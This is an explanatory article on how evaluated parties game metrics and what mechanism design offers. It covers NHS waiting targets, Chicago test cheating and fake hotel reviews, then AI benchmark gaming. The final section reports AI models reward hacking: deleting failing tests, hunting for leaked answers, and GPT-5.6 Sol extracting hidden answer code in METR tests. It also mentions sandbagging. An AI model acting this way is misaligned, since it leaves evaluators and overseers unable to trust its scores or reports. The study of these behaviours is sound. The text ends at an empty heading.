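# Gaming of evaluation metrics, and what mechanism design can do when the evaluated party knows more than the evaluator

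## What is gaming, and what can an evaluator fail to know?

Gaming a metric means using it to get a larger reward without a matching improvement in what the metric is meant to measure. It can happen wherever one party evaluates another by numbers, as when a ministry ranks schools or a laboratory scores a language model on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks). Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies what rules an evaluator should set when the evaluated party knows more than the evaluator and has its own interests.

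A telephone company wants its call centre to solve callers' problems. It cannot listen to every call, so it pays each operator by the number of calls they close. In this example, the company is the evaluator (economists usually say "principal"), the operator is the agent, the number of closed calls is the metric, and solved problems are the target outcome. Agents can also be firms, platforms, AI developers or AI models. A single metric can carry more than one kind of information. *Relying on the Metrics of Evaluated Agents* (Wang, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of food delivery time, which gives information about both how valuable the delivery was and how hard it was to make.

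An operator on this pay scheme can raise her count by getting better at the job. As she learns the product and finds faults sooner, the metric and the target outcome rise together. She can also shift effort towards what the company counts, for example by skipping the notes that would help the next operator, or by persuading a caller to ring back tomorrow, which turns one problem into two closed calls. Or she can falsify the measurement by marking a call as closed while the fault persists.

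Hanging up on a caller falls between shifted effort and falsification, since the call really has ended. In one call centre's records for 1999, about 7% of calls up to October lasted less than ten seconds, and the manager traced most of these to operators who hung up to get extra rest. After the centre took steps to stop this, the share fell to about 2% in the last two months of the year.

Shifted effort may still do some good, because closing calls is part of solving problems. Whether the target outcome rises or falls depends on what the operator neglects. The classic model of this problem, in Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), can explain why a firm might pay a fixed wage even though it has good measures of output. Falsification adds nothing to the target outcome, and it makes the record unreliable for anyone who later wants to learn from it.

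### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Most discussion of the subject draws on two observations from the 1970s. The British monetary economist Charles Goodhart made one of them at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. Central banks had begun to guide policy by monetary aggregates, which measure the quantity of money in an economy. Each bank tended to pick the aggregate that had so far shown the most stable relationship with nominal incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Goodhart acknowledges in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the oil shock and the property boom and bust of 1973–74 would have weakened them anyway, but he was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the aggregates the banks had chosen as targets. He concluded that a statistical pattern is likely to break down once someone leans on it to control something.

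The same account calls Goodhart's remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. It also compares the law with the Lucas critique, the argument in macroeconomics that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so relationships estimated under the old policy are misleading under the new one. Goodhart's version is slightly broader because it also covers the evaluator's conduct. Authorities that have set a target want to report success, and may ignore manipulation that they notice. *Goodhart's law and machine learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) provides a formal model in which people manipulate the inputs of a prediction rule at a known cost.

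*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) points out that the law concerns real regularities, not spurious correlations, and that these regularities depend heavily on the institutions in force when someone collected the data. Before the bonus, a high count of closed calls may well have been a sign of a good operator, but the bonus changes the conditions that made this true.

The American social scientist Donald Campbell wrote that the more heavily people rely on an indicator for social decisions, the more reason others have to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt" the very activity it should be tracking. He was claiming that this use damages both the indicator and the activity it measures. In Texarkana, a school programme paid outside contractors according to the gains in their pupils' test scores, and the contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test.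 The scores no longer measured how much the children had learned, and the children spent their lessons on those answers.

In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) credits Campbell with seeing the problem first and distinguishes Campbell's concern, that participants exploit a metric, from Goodhart's, that an inference fails once the rules change. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", blurs this distinction. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote it in 1997, though it is neither Campbell's nor Goodhart's own wording.

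### Four ways for a metric to come apart from its target

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) classifies the ways a metric can fail by what breaks the link between the metric M and the goal G.

In the *regressional* variant, the metric is the goal plus noise, M = G + noise, so selecting for a high M also selects for lucky noise. Suppose an operator's call count is the sum of skill and luck, which are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread. An operator whose count is 20 calls above average is then expected to be only 10 calls above average in skill. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact metric.

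The *extremal* variant appears when selection pushes the metric into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. An instrument that measures wind speed well in ordinary weather may read too low in a storm beyond its design limits, so its readings stop tracking the damage. A simplified model can fail in the same way even if the world hasn't changed, because the terms it left out were small in the data but are large at the extremes. Five-minute calls may indicate better operators than eight-minute calls do, but that doesn't show that thirty-second calls indicate better operators still.

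The *causal* variant comes from the evaluator's own intervention. If a planner uses a map of wind speeds to choose a site and builds many windmills there, the windmills slow the wind that the map recorded, even if the planner understood the wind perfectly. In the call centre, the company might set its software to close every call automatically after ten minutes. The count would go up without any more callers getting help.

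Only the *adversarial* variant needs another party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two forms of it. In one, an agent who knows which metric the evaluator will use acts so that the evaluator's selection serves the agent's goal. In the other, the evaluator creates the problem by attaching a reward to the metric, M. The agent's goal becomes its original goal plus M, and the agent looks for a cause of M that the evaluator did not account for. They call this the cobra effect, after a supposed episode in which British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and so led people to breed them.

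Gaming, as defined above, falls under the adversarial variant, though the agent usually works through one of the other mechanisms, for instance by pushing a metric to an extreme where it no longer means much. A company that promotes the ten highest scorers among two hundred operators should expect them to perform somewhat worse than their scores suggested, even if all two hundred are honest. That shortfall isn't evidence of cheating, and no change in the operators' incentives would remove it.

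### What the evaluator does not know

Against a strategic agent, everything depends on what the evaluator cannot see. Four gaps matter, and they call for different remedies.

Some *actions* are hidden from the evaluator. The company sees that a call lasted four minutes, but not whether the operator tried. Economists call the resulting problem moral hazard.

An evaluator may also not know the evaluated party's *costs and abilities*, a problem usually called adverse selection. Clemens and Sauermann (2024), in *Making the Right Call*, studied a Dutch telephone company's call centre that replaced a yearly appraisal with quarterly bonuses in April 2011. The bonus was worth up to 12% of the quarter's wages and depended only on a score derived from customers' answers about whether they would recommend the firm. Comparing operators who were eligible for the individual bonus with others who were not,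 they found no effect on average. Operators who had performed well before the change improved their ratings, but weaker operators did not, and they spent longer on each call, which did not count towards the bonus. The proposed explanation is that reaching a threshold takes a weaker operator more effort than the bonus is worth to her. This fits the pattern but is still an inference, because the company's records contain ratings and call times but no measure of effort.

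An evaluator can also fail to know about *outcomes that only the agent sees*. When the operator hears the caller sigh and say that it doesn't matter, the company sees only a closed call. The company knows which question it wants to ask but has no independent way to check the answer.

The last gap is the *unknown unknown*, a relevant variable or task that the evaluator does not know exists. Wang and colleagues model an evaluator that can collect and verify any data it thinks of but does not think of everything. Regulators and online platforms are often in this position. They have plenty of data and the legal or technical power to demand more, but they have difficulty knowing which parts matter.

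An evaluator cannot treat this gap as ordinary uncertainty and put a probability on it, because that requires a list of possible values for the missing variable and a view of how those values are related to effort. Suppose the effort of settling a complaint depends heavily on whether the customer's account sits on an old billing system. A company that knows about the old system but lacks the data can estimate how many accounts are on it and how much longer they take. It can then average over the two cases, or decide that finding out is worth the expense. If the operators could easily show that their accounts were the difficult ones and don't, it can also infer that they probably weren't. A company that has never heard of the old system can do none of this. Even if it estimates the overall spread of effort accurately, it cannot break that spread down by a variable it hasn't thought of.

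A cautious company could reserve some probability for "something we have missed", and this may justify a margin of safety. But the company cannot measure this catch-all or make pay depend on it, because it has no values to observe. Wang and colleagues differ here from Holmstrom and Milgrom, whose principal does not observe some dimensions of the job but knows which ones they are, and can therefore adjust the reward on the rest.

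### Rules for an agent who knows more

A mechanism is a rule, announced in advance, that maps reports and measurements to rewards or permissions. The agent, who knows its own costs and abilities, does whatever serves it best under that rule, which is called its best response. The evaluator anticipates this response and chooses the rule whose consequences it most prefers. This assumes commitment, meaning that the evaluator keeps to the rule after seeing the data.

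In the simplest case, the company hands a batch of old complaints to an outside contractor. Settling the batch is worth £100 to the company and costs the contractor £40 if the complaints are simple or £80 if they are tangled. Only the contractor can tell which kind a batch is, but the company knows that one in four is simple. If the company asks the contractor for his cost and pays whatever he names, he will say £80 every time and make a £40 profit on each simple batch. A mechanism is incentive compatible when truthful reporting is the agent's best choice, so this one is not. Paying a flat £80 for any batch is trivially incentive compatible, because the contractor gains nothing by lying.

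Under the revelation principle, any result a mechanism produces when the agent responds as best it can can also be produced by a direct mechanism, one that just asks the agent for its private information and makes honesty a best choice. This holds even for elaborate mechanisms, such as several rounds of bargaining or a clever questionnaire. The direct mechanism asks the agent for its type (here, its cost), works out what an agent of that type would have done under the original mechanism, and delivers the result. An agent who gained by lying to it would also have gained by acting differently under the original mechanism, which is impossible because the agent was already doing the best it could there. So the evaluator can confine its search to rules that make honesty a best choice. The principle applies only if the evaluator can commit to those rules. If the company cuts the price as soon as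 a contractor admits to a low cost, contractors will stop admitting it. The evaluator must also be able to write down the possible types, since otherwise it does not know what to ask.

Honesty has a price, which the example makes visible. With a single price p, a task worth b to the evaluator, and a probability F(p) that the agent's cost is no higher than p, the evaluator expects to gain F(p) × (b − p). This is the contract that Wang and colleagues use as their starting point. With the company's numbers, and a contractor who accepts whenever the price covers his cost, the possibilities are these:

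| Rule | Batches settled | Company's expected gain | Contractor's expected surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company sees the cost and pays exactly that | all | £30 | £0 |
| Single price of £40 | one in four | £15 | £0 |
| Single price of £80 | all | £20 | £10 |

Given what it knows, the company does best by offering £80 a batch. The contractor then keeps £40 on every simple batch, or £10 on average across all batches. This surplus is his information rent, which he earns only because the company cannot see his cost. No rule can remove it if every batch is to be settled. The contractor needs £80 to accept a tangled batch, so when he has a simple one he can always claim it is tangled and keep £40. Any rule that gets him to report honestly must therefore leave him at least £40 on a simple batch.

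An evaluator who knows less than the evaluated party can lose money by paying rent or by forgoing worthwhile work. Suppose half the batches are simple instead of a quarter. A price of £40 now yields £30 on average and a price of £80 still yields £20, so the company offers £40. It pays no rent, but the tangled batches stay unsettled, although settling each one would have been worth £20 more than it cost.

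If the old billing system is what makes a batch tangled, a company that knew of it could look up the accounts, pay £80 for batches on the old system and £40 for the rest, and recover the whole £30 in the table's first row. The contractor would lose his £10, so he has no reason to mention the billing system, and the company does not know that there is anything to ask about. With other patterns of cost, agents can gain by revealing what they know.

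## How much gaming has been found in public services and on online platforms?

No general rate of gaming is known, because an agent who games well produces the same numbers as one who does the job well. Bevan and Hood (2006) explain in *What's Measured Is What Matters* that when an English hospital reports meeting its targets, the report looks the same whether care has improved, staff have neglected what nobody measures, or someone has altered the data. To tell these cases apart, researchers need a second source of information that the agent does not control.

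Researchers have drawn the most material from England's National Health Service (NHS). From 2001, the Department of Health gave each NHS trust (a body that runs hospitals, ambulances or other services) a published "star rating", a single score based on about 50 kinds of targets. Several targets concerned waiting times, and managers whose trusts did badly risked losing their jobs.

The reported share of patients spending more than four hours in accident and emergency (A&E) departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% between April and June 2004. At the end of March 2003, English hospitals reported almost nobody waiting more than a year for a planned admission. The share of waiting patients who had waited that long was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings.

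### Who keeps the record

The trusts supplied much of the data on which the department judged them, and patients reported longer waits than the trusts did. In 2004–05, official figures showed that 96% of A&E patients spent less than four hours there, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had. Patients can misjudge a wait, so the 19-point gap does not measure falsification. The survey suggests that waits did improve, since its figure was up from 69% two years earlier, but the official figure rose more than twice as much, from 77% in 2002.

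Auditors found some outright misconduct. The National Audit Office reported in 2001 that nine trusts had wrongly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. In 2002 the Audit Commission spot-checked 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19, with evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. But nobody audited the figures systematically. Bevan and Hood point out that a suspicious observer could see a motive for this "audit hole", since ministers wanted good figures as much as the trusts did.

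Gaming can be tested for more sharply when the evaluator takes over the measurement on a known date. China's central government relied on city officials to report air pollution until it began to introduce automatic monitors, which cities adopted on different days. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) used 654 regression discontinuity designs to look for a jump at the moment of the switch in reported levels of PM10, airborne particles no more than 10 micrometres across. Automating the monitoring does not suddenly make the air dirtier, so a consistent jump must come from the measuring or the reporting.

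Reported PM10 immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. This implies that the old reports had left out about a quarter of the pollution that the new monitors recorded (1 − 1/1.35 ≈ 26%).

Poor equipment, rather than dishonest officials, could explain some of this under-reporting. Greenstone and colleagues found more of it in poorer cities and in cities with dirtier air. The link with dirty air fits deliberate falsification, since officials there had more to hide. The link with poverty is harder to interpret, because poor cities may have had worse instruments. Either way, the under-reporting seems to have harmed residents. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose after automation, which suggests that people had been buying too little protection while the reported figures were low.

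Evaluators can also reduce gaming without taking over the measuring instrument. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat made pollution reports more truthful by changing how auditors were assigned and paid.

### What the agent stands to gain

In Chicago's public schools, some teachers and administrators raised their pupils' test scores by altering the answer sheets. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for this cheating by finding classrooms with both an unexpected swing in scores, such as a leap one year that disappeared the next, and a suspicious pattern of answers, such as the same run of answers on many pupils' sheets. Excellent teaching can also produce a leap in scores, but it doesn't usually lead many pupils to give the same answers to the same block of questions.

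Jacob and Levitt estimated with this method that serious cheating took place in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year. The true share could be higher, since someone who changed only a few scattered answers would leave little trace. They later helped the school system choose classrooms for a closely monitored retest. Scores dropped sharply in the classrooms that their algorithm had flagged as likely cases of cheating, while classes with large gains but no suspicious answers kept those gains. The retest therefore distinguished cheating from good teaching, which a rise in scores alone cannot do.

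Fairly small changes in incentives also had a strong effect on cheating in Chicago, and the stakes elsewhere were sometimes large. *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), gives the example of California, where teachers in schools with big improvements could qualify for up to $25,000 in merit pay. In other states, entire school staffs had to reapply for their jobs after years of very poor results.

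Comparing agents who have more to gain with those who have less can also reveal gaming on an online platform. A travel site that ranks hotels relies on its users to rate them, and an owner can game the ratings by writing praise for his own hotel or complaints about the one next door.

Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, looked for evidence of fake reviews without trying to identify individual ones. They compared reviews of the same hotels on TripAdvisor, where anyone could post, and Expedia, where only customers could, so an owner who wanted to plant a review on Expedia first had to book a room. A difference between the sites could simply reflect different travellers, so the researchers also compared independent hotels whose owners had only one property with branded chain hotels whose owners had several. They argued that single-property independents have the most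 to gain from faking, on balance, because an owner with several hotels has more to lose if the deception comes out.

Independent hotels had a larger share of five-star reviews on TripAdvisor, relative to Expedia, than chain hotels did. If the sites differed only in their users' tastes, the difference should have been about the same for both kinds of hotel. Hotels near independents also had more one- and two-star reviews on TripAdvisor than hotels whose neighbours had little reason to fake reviews.

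The comparison can't show how many reviews are fake in total, because any faking that both kinds of hotel do equally cancels out. TripAdvisor's users may also like small independents more than Expedia's users do. That would explain the praise, but it's harder to see why one site's users would like a hotel less because it's next to an independent.

A review site becomes the evaluated party when a regulator asks how well it keeps out fake reviews. The site holds most of the evidence, including which account posted each review and whether the reviewer ever booked a room. If the regulator required the site to delete, within two days, 90% of the reviews it identifies as fake, the site could meet the target by identifying fewer fakes.

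English ambulance trusts had a similar freedom. Their main response-time target applied only to "Category A" calls (immediately life-threatening emergencies), and the share of emergency calls that a trust put in this category ranged from under 10% to over 50%. A regulator that knew which records to ask for could demand them from the site and check its classifications. Outsiders can sometimes use public data instead, as Mayzlin and colleagues did, but their method needed a second site with a different posting rule.

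### Sharp thresholds

The ambulance target was to reach 75% of Category A calls within eight minutes. In 1999–2000 some trusts managed only 40%. The target began to count heavily towards star ratings in 2002–03, and by the end of that year even the worst trust reached nearly 70%.

The number of ambulance responses recorded at each minute should tail off unevenly as the times get longer, with no spike at eight minutes. Some trusts' records did have a spike there, which strongly implied that staff had changed times of between eight and nine minutes to meet the eight-minute target. The Commission for Health Improvement, an inspectorate, found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their response times in this way.

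With an eight-minute cut-off, changing a recorded time from 8 minutes 20 seconds to 7 minutes 59 seconds turns a failure into a success, while changing 14 minutes to 13 leaves it a failure. The temptation to alter times is therefore greatest near the cut-off, which is also where investigators can look for it. Jacob and Levitt likewise warn that "bright line" rules are especially likely to induce cheating.

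Staff can also game a target without falsifying anything. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside A&E until they were confident of seeing them within four hours of letting them in. Others drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations while the department was measuring their performance. Hospitals were also required to give emergency patients a bed within 12 hours, and they met this target by putting trolleys in hallways and counting them as beds. Family doctors had a target to see patients within 48 hours, and many practices would not book appointments any further ahead than that. A voter complained to Tony Blair about this target during the 2005 election campaign.

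Bevan and Hood estimated from the studies they reviewed that 7% to 33% of NHS bodies gamed their targets. The lower figure matches the three trusts out of 41 where auditors found deliberate misreporting, and the higher figure is the share of ambulance trusts with corrected times. The two figures come from different services and different kinds of check, so the true rate for the NHS as a whole could lie outside the range.

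An evaluator can discourage agents from only just meeting a threshold by tightening it based on last year's performance, but this gives agents a reason to hold back, which is known as the ratchet effect. Soviet planners set factory targets this way, and the economist Alec Nove observed that a wise director would exceed the plan by 5% but never by 25%, since the next plan would build on what he had achieved.

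Ministers announced in advance a timetable for cutting the maximum wait for planned hospital admissions in England from 18 months in March 2001 to six months in December 2005. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008) point out in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* that a hospital that kept patients waiting until just under the limit in one year would have them over the lower limit the next year. They found no build-up of patients at the maximum wait.

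### Real gains alongside the gaming

Propper and colleagues tested whether waits for planned treatment had really fallen. England and Scotland shared a health policy until 1999, when the UK government handed responsibility for health in Scotland to a new Scottish administration, which chose not to copy the English regime. The change in Scotland gives an estimate of what would have happened in England without that regime. Relative to Scotland, the average English wait fell by 13 days. Among the patients who waited longest, at the 90th percentile, it fell by 55 days.

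These figures come from hospitals' records of the patients they treated, not from the waiting-list counts that the department used to judge managers. Non-emergency admissions also rose by 11% relative to Scotland, with no reduction in emergency admissions or in the length of patients' stays. The 30-day death rate among patients admitted with a heart attack fell by 2.1 percentage points relative to Scotland.

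*Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) made a similar comparison between England and Wales. After 2001 the two countries differed mainly in what happened to hospitals that failed, and here too the English regime shortened waits. The consequences of failing gave managers a reason to treat people sooner as well as a reason to game.

Hospitals may also have gamed the waiting-time limit. They could remove a patient from the list, or suspend a patient as medically unready or unavailable, which paused the count of waiting time. Both can be proper, so Propper and colleagues checked whether hospitals did them more often under pressure. They measured pressure as the percentage of waiting patients who would exceed the limit by the end of the quarter unless the hospital treated them. For each extra percentage point, admissions rose by about 0.8%, suspensions by 1.9% and removals by 2.7%.

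A third way for hospitals to keep patients out of the count was to class their treatment as part of a scheduled course, such as chemotherapy. This category also grew in England, but the growth began before the targets were introduced and did not track the pressure on hospitals, so the researchers did not attribute it to the targets.

Propper and colleagues' estimates give a rough idea of how much of the response was real. Compared with a hospital under little pressure (at the 10th percentile), one under heavy pressure (at the 90th) admitted about 400 more patients a quarter, removed about 180 more from the waiting list and suspended about 70 more. Even if all the extra removals and suspensions were gaming, treatment accounts for 400 of the 650 cases, or just over 60%. The true share could be higher, because they thought the removals and suspensions were either legitimate upkeep of the list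 or too few to affect patients' outcomes overall. But they acknowledge that their outcome measures cover only treated patients, and so omit anyone who was removed from the list and never had an operation.

The four-hour limit on A&E stays in England produced both distortion and benefit. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023) found a large spike in departures just before four hours. The limit applied to every public hospital in England, so they had no comparison group. To estimate what would have happened without the limit, they fitted a smooth curve to the stays it was unlikely to affect, those under three hours or over 400 minutes, and used the curve to fill in the middle. By this estimate, the limit shortened affected patients' stays by an average of 21 minutes.

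Doctors met the target partly by admitting more people. Gruber and colleagues estimate that a patient's chance of admission rose by 4.6 percentage points. The extra admissions led to no significant increase in inpatient treatment, so many of them appear to have been placeholders that ended the measured wait. They also raised the government's payments for inpatient care by about 5%. But deaths within 30 days, which the researchers could count from official mortality statistics, fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 14%, among affected patients. Without that result, the extra admissions would look like gaming at public expense.

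They compared groups of patients to find out whether shorter waits or extra admissions had saved these lives. For the most serious diagnoses, the target shortened waits more than for other diagnoses, without a larger rise in admissions, and deaths fell more. When the wards were crowded, the target led to fewer extra admissions but shortened waits by about as much, and the fall in deaths hardly changed. Both comparisons suggest that the benefit came from shorter waits.

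The estimated mortality benefit would be too high if staff had chosen to hurry healthier patients, who were less likely to die anyway. The hurried patients were no younger than predicted, and their medical histories were slightly worse, which would make the benefit look smaller than it was. The method also holds fixed the systems that hospitals had built to meet the target, such as screens that tracked each patient's time, so it estimates the effect of the deadline itself and not of the whole policy.

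The effect was smaller over one year. The Institute for Fiscal Studies reports in *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* that the target reduced the one-year death rate among affected patients from 9% to 8.7%, which implies about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13.

Death rates miss many kinds of harm, and publishing them can cause more if surgeons start turning away high-risk patients. One major hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which did not count towards the target. According to its clinical incident forms, 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and Bevan and Hood think the true number is probably higher.

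## How do AI developers and AI models game their evaluations?

An AI model's developer and the model itself can both raise its score on a test. The developer decides what to train the model on, which versions to submit and which results to publish. The model acts during the test, and if it can run programs and open files, it may find a way to pass without doing the task. Evaluators can look for evidence of the developer's gaming in training data and submission records, and of the model's in the log of its actions. Either may sometimes have a reason to want a low score, for instance on a test of dangerous abilities. Researchers call deliberately scoring low sandbagging, and detecting it takes other methods.

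### Training on the test

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers are in the model's training data. This can happen by accident, because developers train language models on huge amounts of web text, including pages where people post benchmark questions and solutions. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions and a model can solve 60% of them without having seen them before. If 100 of the questions leaked and the model has memorized their answers, it gets those 100 right plus 240 of the other 400, and scores 68%. On new, equally hard questions, it would score about 60%.

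An outsider can look for contamination by writing new questions and comparing a model's scores on them with its scores on the old ones, much as the Chicago retest checked suspicious classrooms. The comparison works only if the new questions are as hard as the old ones. Searching the training data would be more direct, but usually only the developer can do that.

A developer can also raise a model's score without using any of the test's questions, by training it on the same kind of task. Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks models, provides some evidence of how much this can help. Its users enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine the ranking. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained models on equal amounts of data but varied the share that came from Arena. As that share rose from zero to 70%,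 the win rate on ArenaHard, a test set drawn from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The Arena data brought only limited benefits on other tasks, which suggests that much of the gain was specific to Arena's kind of prompt.

LMArena, which operates the website, objects to this experiment in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a language model, so the result doesn't show how much the same training would raise a score based on human votes. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that correlation is across existing models, and by Goodhart's law it could weaken once developers train for one of the two tests.

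Training on Arena data isn't always gaming, because the prompts come from real users, and a model that handles them better may well be more useful to those users. Developers have very unequal access to the data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) received under 30% combined.

Developers can drift into this kind of specialisation without planning it. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates six developers who adjust their spending after each round of benchmark scores. The benchmarks give more weight to reasoning and coding than customers do, so developers who follow the scores invest in a different mix of abilities from the one customers need. Because the researchers built this mismatch into the simulation, the result illustrates how a gap between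 scores and customer satisfaction can arise, but isn't evidence of how large the gap is in practice.

### Choosing which version to publish

Near the end of development, a company typically must choose which of several versions of a model to release, all about equally good overall. Arena let developers enter such versions privately and publish only the score of the one they released. Singh and colleagues audited records from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 2 million votes and 243 models from 42 developers. In a sample of votes from early 2025, they identified 27 private versions from Meta, entered ahead of its Llama 4 release, and ten from Google.

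Publishing only the best score inflates it even if the versions are equally good, because each score rests on a limited number of votes and so depends partly on luck. To demonstrate this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with margins of error of about 20 points either way. Four other models ranked between them, so a developer who published only the higher score would have gained those places by luck. On the Elo scale that Arena uses, a 17-point lead means winning only about 52% of votes.

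The advantage grows with the number of entries. A 21-point margin of error, read as a 95% interval, implies that luck has a standard deviation of about 11 points. If luck follows a bell curve, the better of two identical copies will on average score 6 points above its true level, and the best of 27 just over 20 points above. This is the regressional effect in Manheim and Garrabrant's classification, and here it favours the developer.

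Real candidates differ, so choosing the one with the highest score also selects for what voters actually like. Two versions of a larger model, which the researchers' internal tests had rated equally strong, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena accepts that selection creates a bias but thinks it is small. It estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new users vote. It also points out that Singh and colleagues' simulated gain of about 100 points depends on a spread of scores that the researchers chose. This criticism is fair, and the simulated figure is also doubtful because the study reports a gain of 100 points from ten versions in one place and 50 points from 20 versions in another. Still, an 11-point gain would move a model up two or three places wherever four models are within 17 points of each other.

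The operator also replies that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap, so their scores are not evidence of a difference in quality. That is correct, but the experiment was meant to show the effect of luck. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that Arena did not allow ties in its rankings. Luck within the margin of error could therefore move a model up or down the list.

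The two sides also disagree about who could use private testing. Singh and colleagues found no private entries from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew about the option. LMArena says its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and any developer could submit as many versions as LMArena had the capacity to test. It also says it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, the AI company where most of the study's researchers worked. But LMArena promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several versions, which suggests the existing policy had not made this clear.

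LMArena also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. New votes help because they weren't used to choose which version to release, but they can't correct for voters' tastes. The software developer Simon Willison notes that answers with bulleted lists, or of a particular length, tend to do well on Arena, so a company that picks the most popular of 27 versions may be picking it partly for its formatting.

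Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private versions. This would expose selective reporting but would not remove the incentive to submit near-copies. Hays and colleagues analyse a ranking in which every entry is public and a developer cares only about having the top model in a category. Each extra copy then gives the developer another chance at first place, because it gets its own random draw of votes. The copy also changes the competition for every other model, but this effect is small when there are many votes for each pair of models. Submitting a copy therefore helps the developer if the model has a reasonable but uncertain chance of coming first.

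When they wrote, Arena's top model won only 58% of votes against the model in 20th place, so a little luck could move a model many places. Unlimited votes would remove the advantage from luck, but they propose instead using developers' rankings of their own models.

### Test conditions

Test conditions can change a score substantially without any gaming. An AI model usually takes a test through a harness, the software that presents the task, passes on the model's actions and determines what it can remember between steps. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses in September 2026. The model scored 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

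The lower score comes from the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The higher score comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own context management system to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. The two scores also come from different reasoning settings. At the maximum setting, the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter harness. Even with reasoning switched off, it scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter harness.

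Both harnesses are legitimate, because someone comparing models from different companies needs common conditions, while a customer who will use OpenAI's system wants to know how the model performs with it. OpenAI had already complained about the common conditions in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which was about the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize now reports both scores with clear labels, so the higher one doesn't mislead anyone who reads the label.

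The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news coverage widely compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The Next Web had made the same mistake. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

### Models that exploit the test

In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many tasks and uses a reward to strengthen whatever it did in the successful attempts. For programming tasks, the reward often depends on whether the model's code passes automated tests. Reward hacking means obtaining the reward in a way the designer didn't intend. *ImpossibleBench* gives the example of a coding agent that deletes the failing tests instead of fixing the bug. Researchers also use the term when a model does this in an evaluation after training.

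In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave current models unseen programming problems in an environment that could not leak the answers. Nearly every model looked for the answers anyway, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that did leak answers. The pattern fits that explanation, but it would fit others too, since a model would have little use for a shortcut on easy problems.

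Cheating can leave an evaluator unable to say how capable a model is. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR (2026) applied this method to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task disallows. On one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted such runs:

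| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The way an evaluator scores cheating can greatly change a model's success rate. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails the other three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% (three out of six) if the evaluator leaves out the runs with cheating.

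Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved the task honestly if it had tried. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding the runs where the model cheated discards evidence about those tasks, and for GPT-5.6 Sol this left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It based its judgment that the model was not far ahead of others partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI. The model's cheating thus made METR more dependent on OpenAI, which also had the right to review the report before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result of the review, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

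### How often current models cheat

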